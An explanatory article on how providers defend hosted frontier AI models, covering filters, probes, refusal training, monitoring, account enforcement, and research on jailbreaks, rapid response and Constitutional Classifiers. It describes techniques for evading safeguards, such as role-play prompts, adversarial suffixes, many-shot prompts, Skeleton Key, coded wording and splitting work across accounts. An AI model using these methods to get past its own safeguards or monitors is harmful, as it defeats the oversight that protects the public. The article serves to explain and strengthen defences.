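# Securing and auditing deployed frontier AI models as attacks change

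## What a deployment stack contains and what it defends against

A deployment stack is the set of technical and organisational protections that a company keeps around an AI model that outsiders can use. It includes account checks, filters on the text that enters and leaves the model, training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, logs, human reviewers and staff who repair the protections that attackers break. The most extensive stacks protect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Many of these models' capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a model that helps a vaccine researcher understand a pathogen could also help someone modify it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, focuses on weapons of mass destruction, advanced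 cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, but the Forum warns that removing all of it would severely degrade the model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Companies therefore leave most of the capability in the model and try to control its use.

The best-known attack on a stack is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read, hoping to make the model act against the user's wishes.

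A stack protects only a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers. Anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), or downloads them if the developer has published them, can run the model without classifiers, logs or account checks. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

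### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to look for weaknesses in network software and write code that exploits one. A contracted security tester and a criminal could both send that request in the same words. Real stacks differ in their order and run several layers at once, but the request goes through roughly the following checks.

A request arrives with a login or an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer whose software is sending it. The provider can check whether the account is valid and which features it may use, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups. These checks don't depend on the content of the request. A thief with a stolen key passes as its owner, and a single key may carry the traffic of thousands of people when a business builds the model into its own app. For that case,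 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, says customers can attach an identifier for each end user. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the rest.

The next layer is the input classifier, a smaller AI system that judges whether to block the request. Developers can instruct a language model to grade each prompt, which is quick to set up but expensive to run on every message. They can train a dedicated model, which takes longer to build but usually costs less to run. Or they can use a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A probe adds almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model on general release, describes using a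 probe to screen all traffic and pass on whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then decides, taking the probe's verdict into account. OpenAI's monitor for Astra similarly uses a fast topic filter followed by a slower reasoning model. The request for exploit code would almost certainly reach the second stage. Neither stage can determine from the words alone whether the request is part of contracted work, and classifiers also tend to miss requests that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts.

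If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, partly by having it imitate example refusals and partly by rewarding answers that human or AI graders prefer. The model can use the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A reworded request can therefore still draw the capability out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of a set of cyber jailbreaks and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI's attacker models had generated those prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the figures are weak evidence of how either model handles ordinary traffic. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so the model refuses a wider range of borderline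 requests from them.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can catch an exchange that began innocently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a version that monitors the model's activations for signs that harmful text is coming. When it triggers, the system pauses the stream to the user while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then either resumes or stops. Output classifiers miss an answer that is harmless by itself and dangerous only when combined with answers from earlier conversations.

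Many models also run code, browse the web and edit files. Tool permissions limit those actions through sandboxes (sealed-off environments with restricted network access), narrow file access, rate limits and human approval for risky steps. These limits still hold when a prompt injection has succeeded, or when the model oversteps its instructions without any attacker involved. They do not stop the model from giving a harmful answer, and an agent can still do a lot of damage within the permissions its user granted. For Astra, OpenAI adds a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task. The monitor runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the pause. It also cannot pause a conversation if no identifier links its requests.

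The provider then logs the exchange, unless the customer has a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. An audit log in the strict sense records who did what and when, and is protected against later alteration. Logging does not stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but it lets the provider analyse many requests together afterwards. One of Anthropic's methods summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose conduct that is harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign, though a summary may omit a crucial detail. Anthropic's analysts also compare an account's activity with typical patterns and with outside reports of abuse.

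Some flagged accounts go to human reviewers, who can judge ambiguous cases better than software, such as whether an exploit request came from a tester. But reviewers are slow and few, and they have to read other people's conversations. The provider can also act against the account. OpenAI can add monitoring, block more strictly, invite the user to apply for trusted access (looser safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked), or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool", and a banned user may open another account.

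### Three attackers

The least capable attacker is a novice who has copied a jailbreak from a forum. A novice cannot repair the prompt when it fails, and the provider can also find any jailbreak that is public enough for a novice to find. Anthropic monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models. In biology, OpenAI's threat model has long centred on a novice pursuing a known pathogen. OpenAI expects this novice to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, each of which could lead to a refusal or a ban, so it is less concerned about a single answer slipping past one layer.

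A skilled jailbreaker writes new attacks, watches what the stack blocks and adjusts. The published evidence on defenses against such attackers is much less favorable. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, which an outsider cannot. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, and the institute expected to find similar ones.

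OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyber operation takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. The company argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially. This is true only if a failure ends the attempt. If an attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the stack at each of 50 turns, and one failure ends the attempt, they succeed about 0.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). But if they can retry freely, they need only about 56 tries in total on average (50 divided by 0.9). Account enforcement matters because attackers can't retry freely if blocked attempts get them banned.

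An organised group with many accounts attacks that point. It can accept that some accounts will be banned, divide the work so that no single account looks alarming, and steal a trusted user's credentials. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes individually permissible steps that a user combines "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow, as well as compromised accounts among trusted users. Classifiers that check single messages are the least effective defence against such a group. The useful evidence is in sign-up records, activity patterns and logs, and the provider has to link accounts that their owners have tried to keep separate.

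### When the misses multiply

Safety engineers often picture layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The International AI Safety Report does too, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. The stack works only if the holes don't line up, as a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose a deployment stack has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks and can block a request on its own. The chance that an attack gets past all three is the first layer's miss rate, times the second's miss rate on attacks the first missed, times the third's miss rate on attacks the first two missed. If the misses are independent, each of these rates is 10%, so of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, 10 get past the second and 1 gets past the third.

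Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attacks use a single trick that defeats every layer, and that each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, independently. Each layer tested alone still misses 100 attacks, or 10%. But all 50 attacks that use the trick get through the whole stack, so it misses about 5%, fifty times the first estimate. If the trick accounts for all 100 of each layer's misses, the second and third layers add nothing and the stack misses 10%. The miss rate rises further as word of the trick spreads, because attackers choose their methods, and it reaches 100% if they all use it.

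Published figures suggest that checks in real deployments often miss the same cases. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 74.9% of high-risk cyber cases at the prompt, 79.8% at the answer and 80.6% overall. If the two checks missed cases independently, about 5% would have escaped both (0.251 times 0.202), but 19.4% did. For biology, the same calculation gives 1.3%, compared with an actual 5.2%. This reading assumes that the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it. OpenAI does not state this explicitly, but the numbers fit that assumption better than any obvious alternative.

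Some overlap in what the layers miss is probably unavoidable when a company builds them all from similar models. For instance, Anthropic's classifiers are largely versions of Claude, the model they guard, and may share its blind spots. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers and later analysis to "decorrelate" them. Layers that use different kinds of information should overlap less, since disguising a request to fool two text classifiers doesn't change a payment record.

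The multiplication also fails for a filter whose second stage receives only what the first has flagged. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, the pair catches 81%, worse than either alone. Developers accept this because the slow, expensive stage then runs on only a small part of the traffic, and because the filter blocks a harmless request only if both stages flag it.

### What false positives cost

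A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Because almost all requests are harmless, even a tiny false positive rate produces many false positives. The table compares two rates for a hypothetical classifier that receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and catches 90 of the harmful ones. It assumes that a human reviewer would need two minutes to review each blocked request.

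| | Rate of 0.4% | Rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | about 40,000 | about 5,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 90 |
| Blocks for each harmful request caught | about 445 | about 57 |
| Reviewer time | about 1,340 hours | about 170 hours |

At the higher rate, a block is almost no evidence against the sender, which is one reason providers look for a pattern before they punish an account. The higher rate is also realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for an early classifier system and lists it among the reasons that system was hard to deploy.

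A provider can make the classifier less sensitive so that it flags fewer benign requests, but it will then miss more harmful ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found this tradeoff in tests it ran for OpenAI. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1%.

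Some providers use a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 sends flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update to the preceding model cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Its examples of questions that would now trigger fewer fallbacks include interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block. It counts only unintended blocks as false positives, so a security tester's request that falls inside the margin goes to the weaker model without counting as one.

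## 2022 to 2024: safeguards fixed at release and the first test of fast repair

Commercial chatbots in 2022 and 2023 had only a few of these layers. The most important was refusal training, which changed only when the developer updated the model. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), refusals often lagged months behind the newest jailbreaks because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Developers also used red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with the owner's permission or for research. They then trained the model against the weaknesses they found.

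Many providers added moderation filters, which are classifiers that check prompts or answers for categories such as hate speech and violence. They published usage policies listing what customers must not do with a model. Companies could use these policies as a standard for training refusals and as grounds for closing accounts, but the policies could not block anything by themselves. Providers also kept prompts and answers for a limited time so that staff could investigate suspected abuse.

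These early policies covered much more than catastrophic misuse. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested jailbreaks on six models in 13 scenarios forbidden by OpenAI's policy, including malware, legal opinions and political lobbying. Political lobbying had the highest attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack), at 85.5%. Moderation filters helped little. OpenAI's own filter lowered the attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and two others by 3.0 and 1.9.

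### Attacks that beat refusal training

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, and many relied on role-play, asking the model to answer as a character who ignores the usual rules. Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts posted only one prompt, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Five prompts reached a success rate of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Providers could have read these prompts on the same sites as the attackers, but being able to find an attack did not guarantee that they would fix it quickly.

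*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write instructions that the model can follow only by not refusing. Role-play prompts work partly in this way. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that general training covers far more varied text than safety training. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual format or encoding that safety training never covered, and answer it as if it were harmless.

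To test this, Wei and colleagues built attacks based on both principles and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming and 317 that GPT-4 generated. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% of the requests overall. The developers had already trained their models to refuse requests like the 32, so changing a request's form was enough to get past training that covered its subject. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards must be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise attackers can use model abilities that the safeguards can't handle.

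*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., July 2023) automated the writing of jailbreaks. The researchers' program searched for a string of text that made a model likely to start complying when added to the end of a harmful request. The search needed access to model weights, so they ran it on small open models. The strings also worked on commercial models whose weights they had never seen, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The GPT figures may be high because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. A company that kept its weights secret could therefore still face attacks developed on a similar model.

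Many of these strings looked like gibberish, so a filter that blocks improbable text could catch them. Other researchers then automated attacks written in more natural language, which such filters miss.

Many-shot jailbreaking, a later class of attack that Anthropic described in April 2024, took advantage of models that could read longer prompts. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found in *Rapid Response* that the plain version never got past an input classifier, because the classifier could read the harmful examples. They had to alter the prompt so that it also manipulated the classifier, which was itself a language model. Their classifier could read only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), so they cut the middle out of longer prompts. A filter with that limit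 cannot check all of a longer prompt, even when the model it protects can read the whole thing.

### Skeleton Key and the April 2024 guidance

By 2024 some vendors were treating jailbreaks more like ordinary software vulnerabilities, which the finder reports privately and the vendor repairs before details become public. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, published on 26 June by Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer (Russinovich, 2024), describes one such case. Skeleton Key uses several turns to persuade a model to attach a warning to a harmful answer instead of refusing. Once it succeeds, the user can ask for forbidden material directly. In Microsoft's tests that April and May, it worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. GPT-4 resisted it unless the attacker could write the system message, the standing instructions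 that a developer gives a model. Most apps don't let users write this message, but the underlying API does.

Microsoft told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it. It updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and used Prompt Shields, a filter for hostile prompts, to block the attack on models it managed in Azure. *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff* (Davalos, 2024) had reported in March that the company had this filter. Microsoft also added the attack to PyRIT, its red-teaming tool, so other developers could test for it. It advised customers to combine input and output filters with a carefully written system message and abuse monitoring, in which a separate AI system looks for recurring signs of misuse.

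A separate filter made this kind of repair possible without waiting for a new model, but Microsoft's filter did not cover companies that ran Llama 3 on their own computers. Russinovich does not report how many harmless requests the filter blocked or how often the attack succeeded after the repair, so readers could not judge whether a slightly different version would still work. Repair times also varied widely in this period. Tangermann's *One Key to Rule Them All* mentions another ChatGPT jailbreak from 2024 that OpenAI shut down within hours of its announcement.

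Officials at the time were more concerned with protecting the computers and weights. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for organisations that run externally built AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, and it does not cover those that only use a model hosted by another company.

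The agencies recommended encrypting weights and logs, keeping the weights in isolated storage, and requiring two people to approve access to them. They also advised using multifactor authentication for administrators and running the model in a sandbox. Operators should record inputs, outputs and errors, keep tamper-proof backups of the logs, and be able to cut off a suspicious user immediately. If an update caused problems, they should be able to return to the last version known to work.

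These measures would help against a thief or a saboteur, but an authorised user who words a harmful question cleverly can get past nearly all of them. The agencies did recommend adversarial testing and checks on incoming data, but they mentioned prompt injection only as an example of malicious input. They also advised a full evaluation before deploying a new version of a model. Such an evaluation is sensible but takes time, so a provider trying to stop a jailbreak already in circulation has to weigh the delay against the risk of a faulty repair.

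### Why tests on known attacks flatter a defence

OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, and Shen and colleagues tested their collection of jailbreaks on it. About 71% of the prompts now succeeded less than 10% of the time, which suggested that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. The researchers then reworded the most effective prompts, which succeeded 47.7% of the time in their original form. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate to 51.7%, changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. Testing only the original prompts would therefore have understated how often an attacker could succeed.

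A public collection of jailbreaks is a biased sample of the attacks a system will face, because the developer can train against everything in it and attackers abandon prompts that have stopped working. Researchers who study image classifiers had run into the same problem years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the defence changes, the attack has to take the change into account. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that tests against attackers who don't know about the defence are useful only as a sanity check.

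In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. The attackers had plenty of computing power and faced each defence alone, so the results are strong evidence that these defences can fail, but they don't measure how much effort it would take to break several of them combined.

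Reporting a separate success rate for each attack can also hide a weakness. Suppose one attack works on half of a set of harmful requests and another works on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both gets every request answered. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each item by the attack that works best on it. This may still miss attacks that combine techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents evidence that a combination can succeed even when the model has defences against each technique separately.

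### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues held that no existing defence could withstand every jailbreak, and noted that attackers had publicly broken some within hours of release. They proposed rapid response, which means using a few examples of a new attack to update safeguards soon after it is seen. Anthropic later adopted the approach as part of its own safeguards. Peng and colleagues tested whether one or a few examples would be enough to block a whole family of attacks.

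The benchmark, RapidResponseBench, uses six attack strategies. In one, an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. Another hides the harmful request inside an unrelated task, and a third leads up to it over several turns. The others are encoded requests, many-shot jailbreaking and Skeleton Key. The researchers ran each strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied examples for the defence to learn from, the second tested the same form of the attack, and the third tested a changed form, such as one with a different code or a longer many-shot prompt.

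The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each with Llama Guard 2 as an input classifier. Another language model judged whether an attack had obtained a harmful answer.

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak might learn only its exact wording. The researchers therefore generated variations, a step they called proliferation. They gave a language model one observed jailbreak and asked it to identify the strategy, then use it to write a new prompt for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Five defences then used the results in different ways.

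| Defence | How it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts | Largest fall in attack success on both seen and changed forms |
| Regex | Blocks prompts that match text patterns written by a language model | Very effective on seen forms, much less so on changed ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Lost much of its effect on changed forms |
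| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks beside each prompt | Held up better on changed forms than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a protective reminder to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on changed forms than on seen ones |

Guard fine-tuning with one example of each strategy reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on seen forms and 93.6% on changed forms. These reductions are relative, so about 4 of every 1,000 previously successful attacks still succeeded on seen forms, compared with about 64 of every 1,000 on changed forms.

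Much of the gain came from the generated variants. Without them, guard fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across seen and changed forms of the attacks, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of generation attempts. The researchers had repeated the original examples to keep the training sets the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples and not simply from more training. The success rate was roughly 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, though the improvement was uneven. The generator often made mistakes. In one case, it was supposed to write an encoded request for help breaking into a network but wrote a much more innocent question about secure access.

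Peng and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five defences caused more refusals, by margins the researchers considered acceptable, and guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase. The test probably favoured guard fine-tuning somewhat, because the researchers had trained the classifier on harmless WildChat prompts and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. They acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had learned what WildChat prompts look like. They also used a version of the data from which moderation tools had removed inappropriate content, so the results offer little evidence about harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a security tester's request for exploit code.

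### Noticing an attack and recognising its successors

In the experiment, the defender automatically received examples of successful jailbreaks, but a real provider has to find them. Peng and colleagues assume that a provider can detect harmful answers after sending them, even if checking every answer beforehand would be too slow or expensive. They hope that bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses, will reveal many attacks before criminals use them.

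The benefit of a faster repair depends on how soon the provider notices the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers use a new jailbreak successfully 50 times a day, the provider notices 2% of successful uses, and a repair takes three days. On average, the provider notices the attack after 50 uses, or one day, and another 150 uses succeed before the repair is ready. Halving the repair time would prevent 75 of them. But if the provider notices only 0.1% of successful uses, detection takes an average of 1,000 uses, or 20 days, and a faster repair makes little difference. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits harms that require long interaction with a model. If a single answer can do serious damage, the repair may come too late.

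Piet and colleagues tested a system for finding unknown jailbreaks. It looks for harmful answers, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carried, and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the jailbreak as universal. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, but it also flagged about 1% of harmless inputs. Because of these false alarms, they suggest using the system to alert human analysts rather than to retrain classifiers automatically. The system is also more likely to find a popular jailbreak than one that a small group keeps to itself, because each use gives it another chance to detect the jailbreak.

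The other assumption is that new attacks will resemble earlier ones. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained a detector every week on the latest prompts, using the detector's own labels instead of new human ones. When set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the detector they left unchanged caught 95.8%.

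This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough that one week's detector could correctly label most new ones the next week. Piet and colleagues expect the method to perform poorly against a completely new technique. They studied single-message jailbreaks written by hand and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Their data are good evidence about novices who copy prompts from forums, but much weaker evidence about skilled jailbreakers who adjust each attempt.

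Peng and colleagues' results are similarly limited. Their defences had seen at least one example of every strategy in the test, and the researchers chose the variations themselves instead of asking attackers to beat the updated classifier. The 93.6% reduction therefore applies to new versions of familiar attacks. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who understand the rapid response system may design attacks to exploit its weaknesses. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) later confirmed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can submit jailbreaks that corrupt the updating process, so that the classifier blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones.

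## 2025 to early 2026: classifiers trained from written rules and the first full stack

Peng and colleagues trained their defences on jailbreaks that had already worked. In January 2025, Anthropic published a method that instead trains classifiers from written rules about what to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call these rules a constitution and the method *Constitutional Classifiers*. Language models write the training examples from the rules, so developers can build a classifier for a new danger before anyone has attacked the model, and can change it later by editing the rules.

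The classifiers targeted universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a novice cannot check a scientific answer, so a jailbreak helps only if the answers are reliably correct. The novice also needs detailed answers for nearly every step of a long process, so a jailbreak that works on one question in five is not enough.

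### From written rules to a trained classifier

The published example constitution covers chemical weapons. Its harmful half lists activities such as acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the checks on buying them. The harmless half lists related subjects, such as common medicines, household products and school chemistry, as well as requests that are harmful in other ways, such as writing a phishing scam. A classifier trained on these rules should let the phishing request through, leaving the model's refusal training to handle it.

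A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Next, software makes altered copies of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system message or wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination. The helpful-only model also reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones, including multi-turn attacks. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attack examples can make the classifier worse, so they recommend checking that each one works on an unprotected model. Finally, to reduce false positives, they add harmless requests written by contractors.

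The first version used two classifiers, both retrained language models. The input classifier read the prompt and was also trained to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier read only the answer and might fail to decode it.

The output classifier has to judge text that isn't finished, since users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. Let *y* equal 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that *y* equals 1 from the tokens so far. Training minimises this quantity for an answer of *T* tokens:

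L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first t tokens)), summed over t = 1 to T

L_BCE is a standard penalty that grows when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum includes every position, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer as early as it can.

In use, the system permanently stops the answer the first time the estimate crosses a threshold, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Training on this running maximum matches how the system is used and worked better, but it was less stable because only the highest-scoring position then affects what the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues started with the separate estimates and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

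Stopping an answer partway doesn't help if the user has already seen the harmful part. To check how often this happens, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 96.7% of which the system blocked. They cut off each answer blocked by the output classifier at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, about 1.2% of all attempts, the visible part was already harmful.

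### Two versions with different test results

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and the best-known figures don't all come from the same one. People attacked a prototype for two months, and it held up well, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to deploy it. A later version was practical to deploy, but the paper tested it only with automated attacks.

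Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty on the prototype, and 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting ten CBRN questions answered with a single jailbreak. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that a helpful-only model usually gives, and an answer passed if it scored half the helpful-only model's average. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic cites "over 3,000".

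None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no single report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. The best attacks mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it sounded innocent or by drawing out a very long answer that scored points through length.

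A software error caused an apparent universal jailbreak in one report. The system sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, so testing it alone would miss this kind of weakness in the surrounding system.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on the helpful-only model, 14% on the model with refusal training, 2% when they added the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even the helpful-only model rarely gave a passing answer, because participants had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers.

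Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. Suppose a process has 50 steps that must all work, and a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Without classifiers, every answer is fully detailed, and the chance of completing the process is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Suppose that with classifiers, 60% of answers are fully detailed and 40% half-detailed, roughly what the best participant achieved. The average chance of completing a step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 to about 0.0002%. They estimate a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Like OpenAI's argument about long cyber operations, this holds only if one failure ends the attempt, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could recover from some errors.

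The later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless subjects and the chemical-weapons constitution. When Anthropic announced the method in February 2025, it reported that 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Some of these prompts used techniques missing from the training data, but nobody adjusted the prompts in response to what the classifiers blocked.

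The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The 0.38-point figure applies to rules covering only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader CBRN rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

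In early February, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. This time 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The successful methods included using codes, role-playing and replacing sensitive words with harmless ones.

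The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the answer in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same target. Still, the result showed that skilled people could beat a classifier of this kind within days, so the case for deploying it depended partly on how quickly a developer could detect and fix failures.

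### The ASL-3 report

Anthropic made that case in May 2025, when it released Claude 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, and AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies once a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the first detailed public account of a whole deployment stack, describes six measures beyond refusal training and the company's existing safeguards.

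| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Constitutional Classifiers check prompts and answers and block those related to the weapons of concern |
| Offline monitoring | Stronger classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards, when speed and cost matter less |
| Access controls | Staff vet organisations that need answers the classifiers would block, and exempt those they approve |
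| Bug bounty | Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak |
| Threat intelligence | Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys |
| Rapid response | Staff retrain or adjust classifiers, often within 1 to 10 days, or build new defences over weeks or months |

The measures depend on one another. The real-time classifiers make jailbreaks scarce, the next four measures either help Anthropic learn of those that exist or remove reasons to look for them, and rapid response blocks them. Anthropic took this into account when it set its top bounty at $26,000. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a good jailbreak, the bounty pays $520 an hour, which may persuade the finder to report it instead of selling it. Exempting legitimate users also leaves fewer skilled people with a reason to look for a jailbreak.

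The policy requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interprets this as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It says the chance that AI will help someone build such a weapon cannot yet be quantified, and it rejects a stricter reading that would require safeguards to stop every path or work every time. Anthropic's reading is defensible, but the company also wrote the standard and judged its own compliance.

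### Why Anthropic considered the stack sufficient

Anthropic's argument assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and is pursuing a weapon of the kind that the classifiers cover. Such an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working. The most likely source is a publicly available universal jailbreak, because in 2025 these existed for most models without classifiers. If these jailbreaks are hard to discover and are quickly noticed and fixed, the attacker will rarely have one. Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days.

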